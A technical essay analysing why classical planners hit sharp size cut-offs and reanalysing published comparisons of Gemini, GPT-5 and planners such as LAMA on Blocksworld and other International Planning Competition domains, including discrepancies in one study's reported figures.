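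They deliberately chose the tower as a worst case. The trend was less clear on Blocksworld tasks from a planning competition, where nine blocks took only 411 expansions at an error of one but 21,135 at an error of five. Actual heuristics probably have larger errors than these on long plans. In *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains*, Helmert and Mattmüller (2008) found that even the exact length of the shortest relaxed plan is usually only proportional to the true cost, so its error grows with the length of the plan. For the competition domains where optimal planning is NP-hard, an efficient heuristic with a constant error would imply P = NP.

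### From smooth growth to a wall

A* stores every state it has seen, so memory can run out before time does. If each state took up 100 bytes, the 8 GiB that Corrêa and colleagues allowed their planners would hold about 86 million states. By the Gripper formula, A* with an error of one must expand 25 million states for 18 balls and 122 million for 20. The standard Gripper tasks grow by two balls at a time, and A* would solve all of them up to 18 balls and none beyond. All Gripper tasks with the same number of balls are alike, so the success rate would drop straight from 100% to zero.

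In most domains, problems of the same size differ in difficulty, which softens the step. A simple model shows by how much. Let the median time for a problem with *n* objects be *T*₀ × *b*ⁿ, and let the tester stop each run after a time *B*. The success curve crosses one half where the median time equals the limit:

50% size = log(*B* / *T*₀) / log *b*

Now suppose that running times at one size form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 68% of them within a factor *s* of the median in either direction. Success is then 84% where the median is *B*/*s*, and 16% where it is *B* × *s*. The distance between those two sizes is

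transition width = 2 log *s* / log *b*

Suppose *b* = 4, *s* = 2, and the median time at ten objects is 60 seconds. These values are hypothetical, although a factor of 4 is at the low end of the Blocksworld counts above.

| Objects | Median time | Solved within 60 seconds | Solved within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.75 seconds | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 9 | 15 seconds | 98% | over 99.9% |
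| 10 | 1 minute | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 11 | 4 minutes | 2% | 99.8% |
| 12 | 16 minutes | under 0.1% | 82% |
| 13 | 64 minutes | under 0.1% | 14% |
| 14 | 4.3 hours | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

The transition width is one object. Raising the limit from 60 seconds to 30 minutes gives the planner 30 times as long but moves the cut-off by only log 30 / log 4, or about 2.5 objects. The width stays the same because its formula doesn't include *B*. When the 50% size is ten objects, the width is a tenth of that size. For a solver with a constant chance of error at each step, the width is 2.4 times the 50% size.

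In this model, the planner works the same way above ten objects as below. It fails on a typical 11-object problem only because it needs four minutes and the tester allowed one. The sharp drop in success comes from scoring a smoothly rising running time as pass or fail. Anyone who records running times can anticipate the drop, because the times quadruple from seven objects to eight and again from eight to nine, while the success rate is still close to 100%.

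### When the wall is wide

According to the width formula, the fall is gradual if problems of the same size vary a lot in difficulty or if time grows slowly with size. With *b* = 4, a spread of a factor of 10 in either direction gives a width of 3.3 objects. If each object adds only 20% to the time, a spread of a factor of 2 in either direction gives a width of 7.6 objects. With that same spread, if time grows as the cube of the number of objects, the width is nearly half the 50% size, whatever the time limit.

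Real planners can vary much more than this. In *Planning by Rewriting* (2011), Ambite and Knoblock ran a planner called IPP on random Blocksworld problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds. At 20 blocks, it solved 11 of 25 problems in under 100 seconds and ran out of time on the other 14. It solved no problems at the next size tested, 30 blocks, or at any larger size. In the bell-curve model with *s* = 2, if the median time were 1,000 seconds, fewer than one problem in a thousand would take under 100 seconds. Although IPP is a classical planner, 20 blocks lies in a zone of intermittent failure for it. The tested sizes are too far apart to show how wide that zone is.

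Greedy best-first search, which LAMA uses for its first plan, can also have heavy-tailed running times. Cohen and Beck (2018), in *Fat- and Heavy-Tailed Behavior in Satisficing Planning*, tested it on NoMystery, where trucks deliver packages with limited fuel. They varied the ratio of available fuel to the minimum needed. For each ratio, they ran the search on 1,000 random problems, and also 1,000 times on a single problem with small random changes to the heuristic.

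With just enough fuel, nearly all runs were long and there was no heavy tail. With three times the minimum, the same problem usually took much less work, but a few runs took longer than any at the minimum. With still more fuel, almost every run became easy and the tail began to fade. For the longest fifth of the runs at three times the minimum, Cohen and Beck estimated that the chance of exceeding a given amount of work is proportional to that amount raised to the power −0.82.

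With such a tail, a larger budget helps less. In the bell-curve model with *s* = 2, a tenfold increase in budget reduces a failure rate of 16% to less than one in 100,000. With the NoMystery tail, the same increase reduces it only to about 2.4%. This arithmetic also suggests that performance would decline gradually as problems grow. If each added object made every run four times as long, the failure rate would roughly triple per object, from 1% to 3% to 10%. That is an extrapolation, since Cohen and Beck varied the fuel, not the size.

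Cohen and Beck explained the tail in another paper, *Local Minima, Heavy Tails, and Search Effort for GBFS*. Greedy search can enter a region where the estimates are low but no route leads to the goal. It leaves only after expanding the states there that look better than the way out. They measured the depth of such a region by how far the estimate must rise before the search escapes. In all six domains they tested, total work grew roughly exponentially with the depth of the deepest region, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.98.

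In the random NoMystery problems with minimum fuel, the deepest region had a median depth of 9 and a maximum of 14. With twice the minimum fuel, the median was 0, but the maximum was still 13. Most searches with ample fuel never get trapped, but a few get trapped almost as deeply as those with minimum fuel. Restarting with new random choices shortened the tail when fuel was plentiful, but it made matters worse with minimum fuel because a new run usually fell into another deep trap.

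The width of a wall can therefore depend on how tightly constrained the test problems are, even when they all have the same number of objects. Cohen and Beck (2017), in *Problem Difficulty and the Phase Transition in Heuristic Search*, had already found that the hardest problems for greedy search are near the point where random problems switch from solvable to unsolvable, much as in 3-SAT. Mixing tightly and loosely constrained problems in a test set adds variation in difficulty at each size.

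### The same problem without the wall

A sharp cut-off can come from how a planner represents a problem rather than from the problem itself. In Gripper, a planner can treat the balls as interchangeable and record only how many are in each room and how many the robot holds. If it also treats the two arms as interchangeable, the number of states is only 6*n*, which grows linearly instead of exponentially. For 16 balls, that is 96 states instead of about 10 million.

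Ruml's 2024 lecture slides, *Suboptimal Heuristic Search*, present Helmert and Röger's result under the heading "Optimal Search is Provably Impractical". The heading is broader than what Helmert and Röger proved. Their counts apply to algorithms that rule out states using only the heuristic, and they themselves recommended exploiting symmetry to overcome this limit.

Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, proved that finding a shortest plan in Blocksworld is NP-hard. They traced the difficulty to what they call deadlocks. For example, a deadlock occurs when block *a* is above *c* and must end up above *e*, while *d* is above *e* and must end up above *c*. Neither *a* nor *d* can go straight to its final place, so one has to be moved to the table first. If many deadlocks overlap, moving one block aside may resolve several, and the hard part is choosing the smallest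 set of blocks that resolves them all. Without deadlocks, a simple method finds a shortest plan in time that grows at most as the cube of the problem size.

A planner can easily find *some* plan, even with deadlocks, by putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. Gupta and Nau also give a better method, which moves a block directly to its final place whenever possible and puts one on the table only when necessary. Every plan must move each out-of-place block at least once, and this method moves it at most twice, so its plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one.

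When the task is to move a tower's top block to the bottom, this method even finds a shortest plan. For 15 blocks, it finds the 28-move plan with almost no search, whereas A* with an almost perfect heuristic has to expand over 100 million states. A* has no Blocksworld-specific rule to determine sooner whether a shorter plan exists.

*Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world* (Slaney and Thiébaux, 1996) showed that several near-optimal methods can run in time proportional to the number of blocks. Their programs handled 10,000 blocks in a second. The plans can be twice the optimal length in the worst case, but on large random problems they were much closer to optimal on average. Ambite and Knoblock cite experiments by Slaney and Thiébaux in which the simplest method, putting everything on the table, produced plans about 1.22 times the optimal length. In *Blocks World Revisited*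 (2001), Slaney and Thiébaux recommend the best of these special-purpose methods as a standard of comparison for general planners.

They also wrote BWOPT, a program that finds shortest plans, and report on their *Blocks World* web page that it copes well with up to about 150 blocks. NP-hardness means only that no known method is fast on every problem as size increases. It doesn't determine the size at which a particular program will start to fail, and most random problems of a given size may still be manageable.

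These results complicate any comparison between classical planners and language models on Blocksworld. A general planner such as LAMA receives the rules of the domain but no method for solving it, while a language model may have learned the table method from its training text. A model that follows this method needs little search. With 150 blocks it needs at most 300 moves, or 600 actions if picking up and putting down count separately, and the main difficulty is writing them all out without a mistake. The method does not guarantee a shortest plan, however, so a model that has to find one faces the same choices about how to break deadlocks as a search program.

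## Gemini 3 Pro against classical planners in Blocksworld

The Blocksworld problems that Bohnet and colleagues gave to Gemini 3 Pro contain no deadlocks, so a solver never has to work out which blocks to set aside. In most of the tests, removing whatever covers the wanted blocks and then stacking them gives a shortest plan. The hard part for a language model is finding the right blocks in a long, scrambled list and then writing out hundreds of actions without a mistake. A general planner isn't given this simple method, so it has to search.

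### Four series of problems

Each problem starts with a number of towers. In three of the four series, the task is to build one new tower from a few named goal blocks, and the other blocks may end up anywhere. In the fourth, High Towers, the solver has to dig out a single goal block.

| Series | What grows | What stays fixed | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | height of the towers, from 8 to almost 1,000 blocks | 12 towers, one goal block | 48 |
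| Harvest | number of towers, from 4 to 207 | 5 to 8 blocks per tower, one goal block in each | 43 |
| Interleaved Harvest | number of towers, from 2 to 100 | 5 to 8 blocks per tower, two goal blocks in each | 50 |
| Grand Challenge | towers, heights and goal blocks together | nothing | 33 |

The generator accepted a new problem only if its shortest plan was at least as long as the previous one's, so every series is ordered by plan length as well as size. The Grand Challenge series runs from 6 towers with 2 goal blocks to 98 towers with 21 goal blocks.

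For problems with at most one goal block per tower, a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

2 × (number of blocks on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

The smallest Grand Challenge problem has 50 blocks, and its only goal is to have b3 on b16. Seven blocks lie on top of b3 and three on top of b16. Taking a block off and putting it on the table takes two actions, so clearing both takes 20. Picking up b3 and stacking it on b16 takes two more, for 22 in total. No plan can be shorter, because b3 and the ten blocks cleared away must each move at least once, and every move takes two actions. Block b16 never has to move, because it is the bottom block of the new tower.

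This formula always gives an even number, but all the plan lengths listed for High Towers are odd. Odd lengths would make sense if the goal there was to hold the block, which adds one action for lifting it. A listed length of 619 would then mean removing 309 blocks and picking up the one beneath them.

Interleaved Harvest is slightly harder. Each tower contains two goal blocks, one above the other, and a shortest plan moves the upper one straight to the new tower as soon as it is free. A solver that puts it on the table first wastes two actions.

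All solvers received the starting position as a list of facts in scrambled order. The fact that block b34 is on b3 may be far in the list from the fact that b26 is on b34. A solver therefore has to look up the blocks above b3 one at a time, and in the taller towers there are hundreds of them.

### The same problems in the language of graphs

Bohnet and colleagues compare this to the path-star task, which Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024 as a hard test for models that predict one token at a time. A path-star graph has a central node with several separate paths leading out from it. To reach a given end point, a model must choose the correct path at its first step, although only the far end of the path shows which one is correct. In Blocksworld, the table corresponds to the central node and each tower to a path.

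The researchers also rewrote every High Towers, Harvest and Grand Challenge problem as a graph puzzle. The table became a root node, the hand became a "transfer node" with room for one connection, and a block with nothing on it became a leaf. The four Blocksworld actions became operations such as DETACH_NODE and ATTACH_TO_ROOT. Every plan for one version translates directly into a plan for the other. If Gemini had only memorised phrases about stacking blocks, it should do much worse on the graphs.

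The rewriting only partly disguises Blocksworld. "Root" and "leaf" are standard terms for trees in computer science, and the rewritten problems mark which nodes are leaves. Corrêa and colleagues used a stricter disguise, replacing all names with random strings. The reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later version, showed that it still consistently recognised Blocksworld from the structure of the actions alone. Success on the graph version therefore doesn't rule out that Gemini 3 Pro recalled a known method for Blocksworld.

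### Sixty seconds against 65,536 tokens

The two classical planners were LAMA, which is satisficing, and A* with LM-Cut, which is optimal. Each had 60 seconds per problem. Gemini received the rules, one solved example with four blocks, and the problem itself, and ran at its highest reasoning setting. The plan validator VAL checked the plans.

Gemini had no comparable time limit, but its output was limited to 65,536 tokens, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview* page. Bohnet and colleagues don't report how long Gemini took or what hardware and memory the planners used. The comparison therefore shows how each solver performed under its own limits, and a different time limit could have changed the planners' cut-offs.

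A* with LM-Cut solved only one problem, the five-step plan at the start of High Towers, though the main text gives the number as zero. It failed even on the 22-step problem above. These failures are weak evidence about optimal planning in general, since the special-purpose program BWOPT finds shortest plans for problems with about 150 blocks.

### The outcomes in order of size

The following table shows outcomes from the appendix, with problems ordered from smallest to largest in groups of five. A tick is a valid plan and a dot is a failure. For High Towers, the table covers the first 30 problems, up to a height of about 590 blocks. Every solver failed beyond that height.

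| Series | Solver | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge | LAMA | ✓✓✓✓✓ ✓✓··· ····· ····· ····· ····· ··· |
| Grand Challenge | Gemini | ✓✓✓✓✓ ✓✓✓✓✓ ✓✓✓✓✓ ·✓··· ····· ····· ··· |
| Grand Challenge | Gemini, graph version | ·✓✓✓✓ ✓✓··✓ ···✓· ···✓✓ ··✓✓· ·✓··· ··✓ |
| High Towers | LAMA | ✓✓··· ····· ····· ····· ····· ····· |
| High Towers | Gemini | ✓✓✓✓✓ ✓✓✓·✓ ✓·✓·✓ ✓···· ····· ····· |
| High Towers | Gemini, graph version | ✓✓✓✓✓ ✓✓·✓✓ ✓···✓ ·✓··· ···✓· ·✓··· |
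| Interleaved Harvest | LAMA | ✓✓✓✓✓ ✓✓✓✓✓ ····· ····· ····· ····· ····· ····· ····· ····· |
| Interleaved Harvest | Gemini | ✓✓✓✓✓ ✓✓✓✓✓ ·✓✓✓· ✓✓·✓· ····· ····· ····· ✓··✓· ····· ····· |

As Bohnet and colleagues describe, LAMA solves every problem in each series up to some size and none beyond it. This includes the Harvest series, which is missing from the table. There, LAMA solves the problems with 4 to 24 goal blocks and fails from 29 on.

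Gemini has a clear zone of intermittent failure in High Towers. It solves the first eight problems, then five of the eight with heights from 168 to 308, and none of the taller ones. The zone is wider in Interleaved Harvest, where Gemini first fails at 22 towers and last succeeds at 78, after a run of 16 failures between 40 and 70 towers.

For Harvest, the appendix lists 20 of the 43 results, including all 14 of Gemini's successes on the standard version. Problem sizes increase in steps of about five, so the gaps in the list are probably failures. If so, Gemini first failed at 39 goal blocks and solved about half of the problems between that size and 104 goal blocks, the largest problem it solved.

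But in the Grand Challenge, Gemini's results on the standard version look almost like LAMA's. It solves 15 problems in a row, fails one whose shortest plan has 502 steps, solves the next, whose shortest plan has 536, and fails the remaining 16. Bohnet and colleagues describe Gemini as entering a zone of instability in this series, yet the zone consists of only one failure and one success. They place its start at a "problem volume" (height × towers × goal blocks) of roughly 40,000, although Gemini's last success is at about 20,000.

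Fitting a logistic curve, a standard S-curve, to the individual outcomes makes the four series comparable. The Harvest figures depend on the assumption that the gaps in the list are failures.

| Series | LAMA's last success / first failure | Gemini's 50% size | Gemini's transition width | Width divided by 50% size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers (height) | 28 / 48 | 260 | 160 | 0.6 |
| Harvest (goal blocks) | 24 / 29 | 71 | 65 | 0.9 |
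| Interleaved Harvest (towers) | 20 / 22 | 36 | 39 | 1.1 |
| Grand Challenge (towers) | 23 / 26 | 51 | 8 | 0.15 |

The last column would be 2.4 for a solver with a constant chance of error per step, and it was 0.1 in the earlier example of a search program with a fixed time limit. So Gemini's decline ranges from fairly gradual to almost a sharp cut-off, depending on the series. These widths are rough estimates because there were so few mixed outcomes. The Grand Challenge width is especially rough because it depends on a single pair of out-of-order results.

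A constant error rate also describes the Grand Challenge results poorly. If the error rate were constant, with a 50% size of about 519 steps, Gemini would have about a 5% chance of solving all of the first 15 problems and about a 0.2% chance of failing all of the last 16. Gemini is more reliable on short plans, and less reliable on long ones, than a constant error rate would imply.

Gemini's results are strangest on the graph version of the Grand Challenge. It fails the easiest problem, with 22 steps, and solves the largest, with 1,284. It solves six of the first seven problems, two of the next 11 and six of the last 15, so size hardly predicts the outcome beyond the first few problems. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the graph formulation can "unlock deeper structural reasoning" on the hardest problems. On the last 16, the graph version has six successes and the standard version has none,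 a gap that would be unlikely by chance alone. But for eight of those 16, the standard version returned no plan at all, and the paper doesn't explain why. The model may have run out of tokens, or the request may have failed. Until the cause is known, the missing plans are as plausible an explanation for the gap as a difference in reasoning.

### One problem per size, one run per problem

Each size appears only once in the appendix, so plotting a success curve requires pooling neighbouring sizes. Each problem was also run only once, so it's impossible to tell whether the failure at a height of 168 came from the problem itself or from an unlucky run.

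Comparing the two versions is a weak substitute for a second run, because both pose the same underlying problems. If some problems were harder than their neighbours, both versions should tend to fail on them. In High Towers, both versions have mixed results at heights from 148 to 328, a range that contains ten problems. The versions agree on five of these and differ on five, as we would expect from two independent series of coin tosses. This suggests, weakly, that outcomes vary more from run to run than from problem to problem, but ten problems are too few to be sure, and the wording also differs between the versions. Bohnet and colleagues interpret the same disagreements as a sign of "partially orthogonal reasoning pathways", but chance alone would also produce them.

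Twenty runs on each of the eight problems between 168 and 308 would answer the question. However, it may no longer be possible to repeat the experiment exactly, because Google has shut down the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro.

The success rates in the main text also don't match the appendix. The text puts Gemini's success rate at about 58% for both Harvest and Interleaved Harvest, but the appendix lists 14 valid plans out of 43 (33%) for Harvest and 18 out of 50 (36%) for Interleaved Harvest. The text's figures for shortest plans, 21% and 10%, do match the appendix. In the text, failures on the Harvest graphs begin at around 90 goal blocks, but the appendix lists failures at 29, 34 and 79.

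### How good are the plans?

Bohnet and colleagues emphasize the quality of Gemini's plans, writing that the model shifts directly from perfect optimality to complete failure, with no gradual loss of quality. This is true in High Towers and the Grand Challenge, where all 29 valid plans for the standard version are as short as possible, but not in the other two series. In Harvest, five of the 14 valid plans are longer than necessary. One has only two extra steps, three are about 20 to 25% too long, and the plan for 34 goal blocks has 456 steps instead of 268.

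In Interleaved Harvest, only five of the 18 valid plans are shortest plans. The other 13 are between 20 and 46% too long. Their lengths suggest how Gemini made them. Suppose a solver puts every block on the table and then builds the new tower. With 6.5 blocks per tower on average, *n* towers require about 11*n* actions to take apart and 4*n* − 2 to stack the goal blocks, or 15*n* − 2 in total:

| Towers | Shortest plan | Everything on the table first (estimate) | Gemini's plan | LAMA's plan |
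|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84 | 118 | 110 | 84 |
| 12 | 152 | 178 | 182 | 260 |
| 16 | 190 | 238 | 236 | 326 |
| 20 | 238 | 298 | 302 | 614 |
| 24 | 264 | 358 | 356 | failed |
| 34 | 390 | 508 | 510 | failed |

Ten of the 13 plans are within about 4% of this estimate. The match is circumstantial because the exact tower heights aren't listed, but Corrêa and colleagues saw the same strategy in the reasoning of the Gemini models they tested, which often unstacked all blocks to the table and built the goal from scratch.

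When each tower contains at most one goal block, a solver that removes only the blocks above the goal blocks gets a shortest plan without comparing alternatives or proving that nothing shorter exists. This helps explain Gemini's perfect record in the Grand Challenge. When a shortest plan requires a little more foresight, as in Interleaved Harvest, Gemini usually fails to find one.

The comparison with LAMA is also mixed. With eight and ten towers, LAMA found the shortest possible plans, while Gemini's were 31% and 25% longer than necessary. From 12 towers on, Gemini's plans were much shorter than LAMA's, and at 20 towers LAMA's had twice as many steps as Gemini's. Bohnet and colleagues write that LAMA's plans in this series are consistently less efficient than Gemini's, but the results for eight and ten towers contradict this.

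A short program that does no search would beat all three solvers on every problem in the study. Much like Gupta and Nau's method, it would uncover and place the goal blocks one at a time, from the bottom of the new tower up. Bohnet and colleagues say that Gemini succeeds because it splits the task into independent parts and solves them one after another. Their claim that Gemini bypasses exponential complexity is fair as a comparison with LAMA, but that complexity comes from how a general planner searches, not from these problems.

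### What stopped LAMA

Bohnet and colleagues attribute LAMA's sharp cut-off to an explosion of the search space. But before LAMA can search, it must turn the general rules into a list of all specific actions, such as "stack b7 on b12", a step called *grounding*. With *n* blocks, there are *n* ways to pick one up, *n* ways to put one down, *n*(*n* − 1) ways to stack one on another, and *n*(*n* − 1) ways to unstack one from another. That makes 2*n*² actions, or 5,000 for 50 blocks.

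In the Grand Challenge, the last problem LAMA solves has about 380 blocks and the first it fails has about 455 (estimated as the number of towers times their average height). The failed problem has about 414,000 possible actions, but its shortest plan has 112 steps and involves only 57 blocks. A program that first discarded the other 400 or so blocks would leave LAMA with about 6,500 possible actions, far fewer than it handled in other problems.

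Other experiments have run into this limit. *Polynomial-Time in PDDL Input Size* (Lauer, Torralba and colleagues, 2021) tested Fast Downward, the planning system on which LAMA is built, on Blocksworld tasks with 100 to 1,900 blocks. Given 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory, it could ground the tasks with 100 and 300 blocks but none with 500 or more. The limit is even clearer in *MinePlanner* (2023), a set of planning tasks in Minecraft worlds full of irrelevant objects. Fast Downward, in the LAMA configuration, ran out of memory on most tasks while still translating them. On the tasks it did translate, the search took a few seconds at most.

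The block counts in the four series make it possible to narrow down the cause:

| Series | Blocks at LAMA's last success | Blocks at its first failure | Goal blocks at its first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | 366 | 606 | 1 |
| Grand Challenge | 380 | 455 | 6 |
| Harvest | 156 | 189 | 29 |
| Interleaved Harvest | 130 | 143 | 44 |

In Harvest and Interleaved Harvest, LAMA failed on problems with fewer than 200 blocks. It grounded and solved other types of problem with about 380 blocks within the same 60-second limit, so grounding can't be what stopped it. The likely cause is the large number of goal blocks, which gives the search many more choices and orders to consider. LAMA's plans also became much too long just before it failed, a sign that its heuristics were guiding the search poorly.

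High Towers and the Grand Challenge have few goal blocks, and both cut-offs are compatible with a limit of around 400 blocks. That would fit a planner that spends most of its minute processing actions, but it isn't proof, because the plans also get longer. Bohnet and colleagues don't report how the time was divided, and they once describe the 60 seconds as a limit on search time, which might exclude grounding. Even if it does, LAMA would have to evaluate its heuristics over hundreds of thousands of actions for each state, so many irrelevant blocks would still slow it down.

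How far a longer time limit would move the cut-off depends on what takes up the planner's time. If search time grows exponentially with the number of goal blocks, raising the limit from one minute to thirty would add only a few blocks. If the time goes into processing actions, whose number grows with the square of the number of blocks, the longer limit could be enough for about five times as many blocks, provided the planner doesn't run out of memory.

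### What stopped Gemini

Gemini's interface shows how many tokens the model spent on reasoning. Bohnet and colleagues found that in every series, Gemini's valid plans took about 47 tokens per step of the shortest plan. Failed attempts tended to have high token counts. They conclude that Gemini works through the problem step by step and fails when this takes more tokens than it can generate.

At 47 tokens per step, however, the 502-step problem that Gemini failed in the Grand Challenge needs about 24,000 tokens, and its first failure in High Towers, with a 301-step plan, needs about 14,000. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives the same output limit as the developer page, about 64,000 tokens. Writing out the final plan uses perhaps another ten tokens per action, but both totals are still under half the limit. A shortage of tokens could explain these failures only if the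 model used far more tokens per step than it did on the problems it solved. This may have happened, but the paper doesn't list token counts for individual problems. Failures would also be concentrated at high token counts whatever their cause, because they are more common on large problems, which take more tokens anyway.

The lengths of the failed plans are better evidence. On the standard version of High Towers, the model failed nine times with towers of up to 428 blocks. Eight of the failed plans have exactly the right number of steps, and the ninth is two steps short. A model that had run out of tokens could hardly have written a complete plan of 773 steps. These plans more likely contain a slip, such as a wrong block name or two actions in the wrong order.

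Plans for taller towers fail differently. The appendix lists 11 failed plans for heights of 448 and above, and five of them stop around halfway or much earlier. One has 55 steps where 1,321 are necessary. Bohnet and colleagues suggest a token limit as the cause, which is more plausible here because these plans would need 40,000 or more reasoning tokens. But two of the 11 have exactly the right length, and on the graph version Gemini produced a valid plan with 1,284 steps, which would take about 60,000 tokens at 47 per step.

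At least two things probably go wrong as problems grow. Between about 300 and 800 steps, Gemini usually completes the plan, but some of the completed plans contain a mistake. Beyond that, it often abandons the plan or stops partway through. The first failure creates the zone of intermittent failure, and the second helps to end it. The graph results fit the first part of this account, since 12 of the 19 failed plans in the Grand Challenge have the right length, including the one for the 22-step problem.

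### Simulation or geometry

Bohnet and colleagues offer two explanations for Gemini's success on large problems. The first is *serial simulation*, in which the model runs an algorithm in its reasoning text and uses the text as memory. It picks a goal block, looks up what is on top of it, then what is on top of that, until it reaches the top of the tower. The second is *geometric memory*, in which the model stores blocks of the same tower close together in its internal representation, so it can find the right tower without following every link.

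They favour the first, and the published reasoning for the 22-step problem supports them. Gemini started from the fact that b34 is on b3 and traced the tower upwards. It listed all seven blocks above b3 and the three above b16, drafted the plan, and rechecked the block names. Google's interface provides only a summary of the reasoning, but the summary describes a definite procedure.

The steady 47 tokens per step doesn't show whether the model keeps track of the state after each action or merely applies the rule "take everything off, from the top down". Any method that writes each step a fixed number of times will use tokens in proportion to the length of the plan. At around ten tokens per action, 47 would be enough to write each one four or five times, for example in a list of blocks, a draft and a check. Bohnet and colleagues draw the same distinction in a footnote and admit they can't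 rule out that the model only applies the rule.

Their result and an earlier one on OpenAI's o1-preview can both hold. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found that the number of reasoning tokens o1-preview used on Blocksworld did not track the number of states a search algorithm has to expand. Plan length is different from the amount of search, so a model that clears towers by rule would use more tokens on longer plans but, for plans of the same length, about the same number however many states a planner would have to examine.

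The case for geometric memory rests mostly on the puzzle of how the model finds the right facts in a shuffled list without reading through all of it each time. Language models of this type routinely compare each new token with all earlier tokens, so they can look up "what is on b3?" among thousands of facts without a map. Noroozizadeh and colleagues did observe map-like arrangements in 2025, but only in models that had learned a graph through training, while Gemini received each problem for the first time in its prompt. Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge this difference and leave the question open, since answering it would require access to the model's internal activations.

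Simulation and geometry are both accounts of how Gemini gets plans right, but neither predicts where it will make mistakes. If each lookup works 99.9% of the time, the model would succeed on 74% of chains with 300 links and 37% of chains with 1,000, whether it finds each link by reading or by some internal map. Finding the cause of the intermittent failures would require the position and type of the first invalid action in each failed plan. VAL checks plans action by action, so this information should be easy to collect, but the appendix gives only the length of each plan and whether it passed.

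## Eight competition domains: does the contrast hold elsewhere?

Blocksworld results may overstate how well language models plan, because a short rule solves Blocksworld and many published texts describe that rule. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp made the widest comparison beyond Blocksworld in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (2025), and extended it to newer models in 2026. The comparison uses eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition (IPC), a contest between planning programs. The best language models have caught up with classical planners in total score, but the two kinds of solver succeed in different domains.

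### 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks per domain, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. The tasks covered the same range of sizes as the competition's. Each prompt contained the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task, and LAMA ran only its first, greedy search. Any valid plan counted, however long.

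| Solver | Tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 |
| LAMA | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a newer planner | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 |

The GPT-3.5 version dates from January 2024, so language models went from nothing to the top of this table in roughly two years. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) shows an intermediate stage. It tested nine models on 93 problems from older competitions. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, each solved 63% of the problems, while LAMA solved all but two.

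Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Scorpion Maidu by 11 tasks. Each task was attempted only once, so a second run could easily change that lead by several tasks in either direction.

### What stops each kind of solver

GPT-5 and LAMA are almost level overall, but only because large differences cancel out:

| Domain | Task | Sizes | LAMA (of 45) | GPT-5 (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | collect spanners, tighten nuts at a gate | 1–474 spanners | 15 | 45 |
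| Childsnack | make sandwiches, some for children with allergies | 4–284 children | 18 | 38 |
| Floortile | paint a pattern on floor tiles | 12–899 tiles | 10 | 10 |
| Transport | deliver packages by vehicle | 3–49 vehicles | 33 | 27 |
| Sokoban | push boxes to marked squares | 1–78 boxes | 21 | 15 |
| Blocksworld | restack blocks | 5–477 blocks | 28 | 21 |
| Miconic | take lift passengers to their floors | 1–470 passengers | 45 | 35 |
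| Rovers | collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 1–29 rovers | 34 | 14 |

GPT-5 solved 50 more tasks than LAMA in Spanner and Childsnack combined, but 49 fewer across five other domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same strengths and weaknesses. It solved all 45 Spanner tasks, but only 36 in Miconic and 16 in Rovers.

Spanner is hard for LAMA because of the delete relaxation, the simplified task behind one of its heuristics. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor to the gate, and each spanner works only once. In the relaxed task a used spanner stays usable, so one spanner seems enough for every nut. Once the worker holds one, picking up another doesn't lower the heuristic's estimate, while walking on does. The search therefore reaches the gate with too few spanners and no way back. It then has to try other sets of spanners the worker could have picked up, and *s* spanners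 allow 2ˢ sets. A language model can avoid this search by following the simple rule of picking up every spanner on the way.

Childsnack has a similar trap. If the planner uses gluten-free bread for children who could eat any bread, it may have none left for those with allergies, but in the relaxed task bread never runs out. These explanations follow from how the heuristic works, but Corrêa and colleagues did not test them.

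In Miconic, by contrast, no action can make the task unsolvable, because the lift can always go back for a passenger. Finding a shortest plan is still hard, as Helmert and Röger showed, but greedy search gets steady guidance towards *some* plan. LAMA solved every task, with plans of up to 1,438 actions. A language model can follow an easy rule, fetching passengers one at a time, but it has to write out the whole plan correctly, and even a tiny error rate per step adds up over that many actions.

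Rovers plans are both long and irregular. Each rover has its own equipment and passable routes, so the model has to look up different facts at almost every step. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) points out that plan length alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because a long Gripper plan repeats one pattern, while a short Blocksworld plan may involve goals that interfere with each other.

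Sokoban is difficult for both kinds of solver. A box pushed into a corner is stuck for good, and no simple rule avoids every such mistake. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason why language models have trouble with this. It tested small open models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on 1,040 questions about parts of planning. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about whether an action is possible and what it changes, but hardly improved answers about which states are still reachable or which facts every plan must achieve. Strength on the first kind of question did not make up for weakness on the second. It is unknown whether this holds for models as large as GPT-5.

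### The same tasks with meaningless names

Corrêa and colleagues ran all 360 tasks again with random strings in place of the names, which makes no difference to LAMA. The number of tasks each language model solved, before and after renaming, was:

| Domain | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 45 → 38 | 30 → 39 | 38 → 34 |
| Childsnack | 38 → 33 | 38 → 25 | 33 → 28 |
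| Floortile | 10 → 3 | 6 → 5 | 5 → 0 |
| Transport | 27 → 21 | 22 → 27 | 16 → 9 |
| Sokoban | 15 → 7 | 9 → 5 | 10 → 0 |
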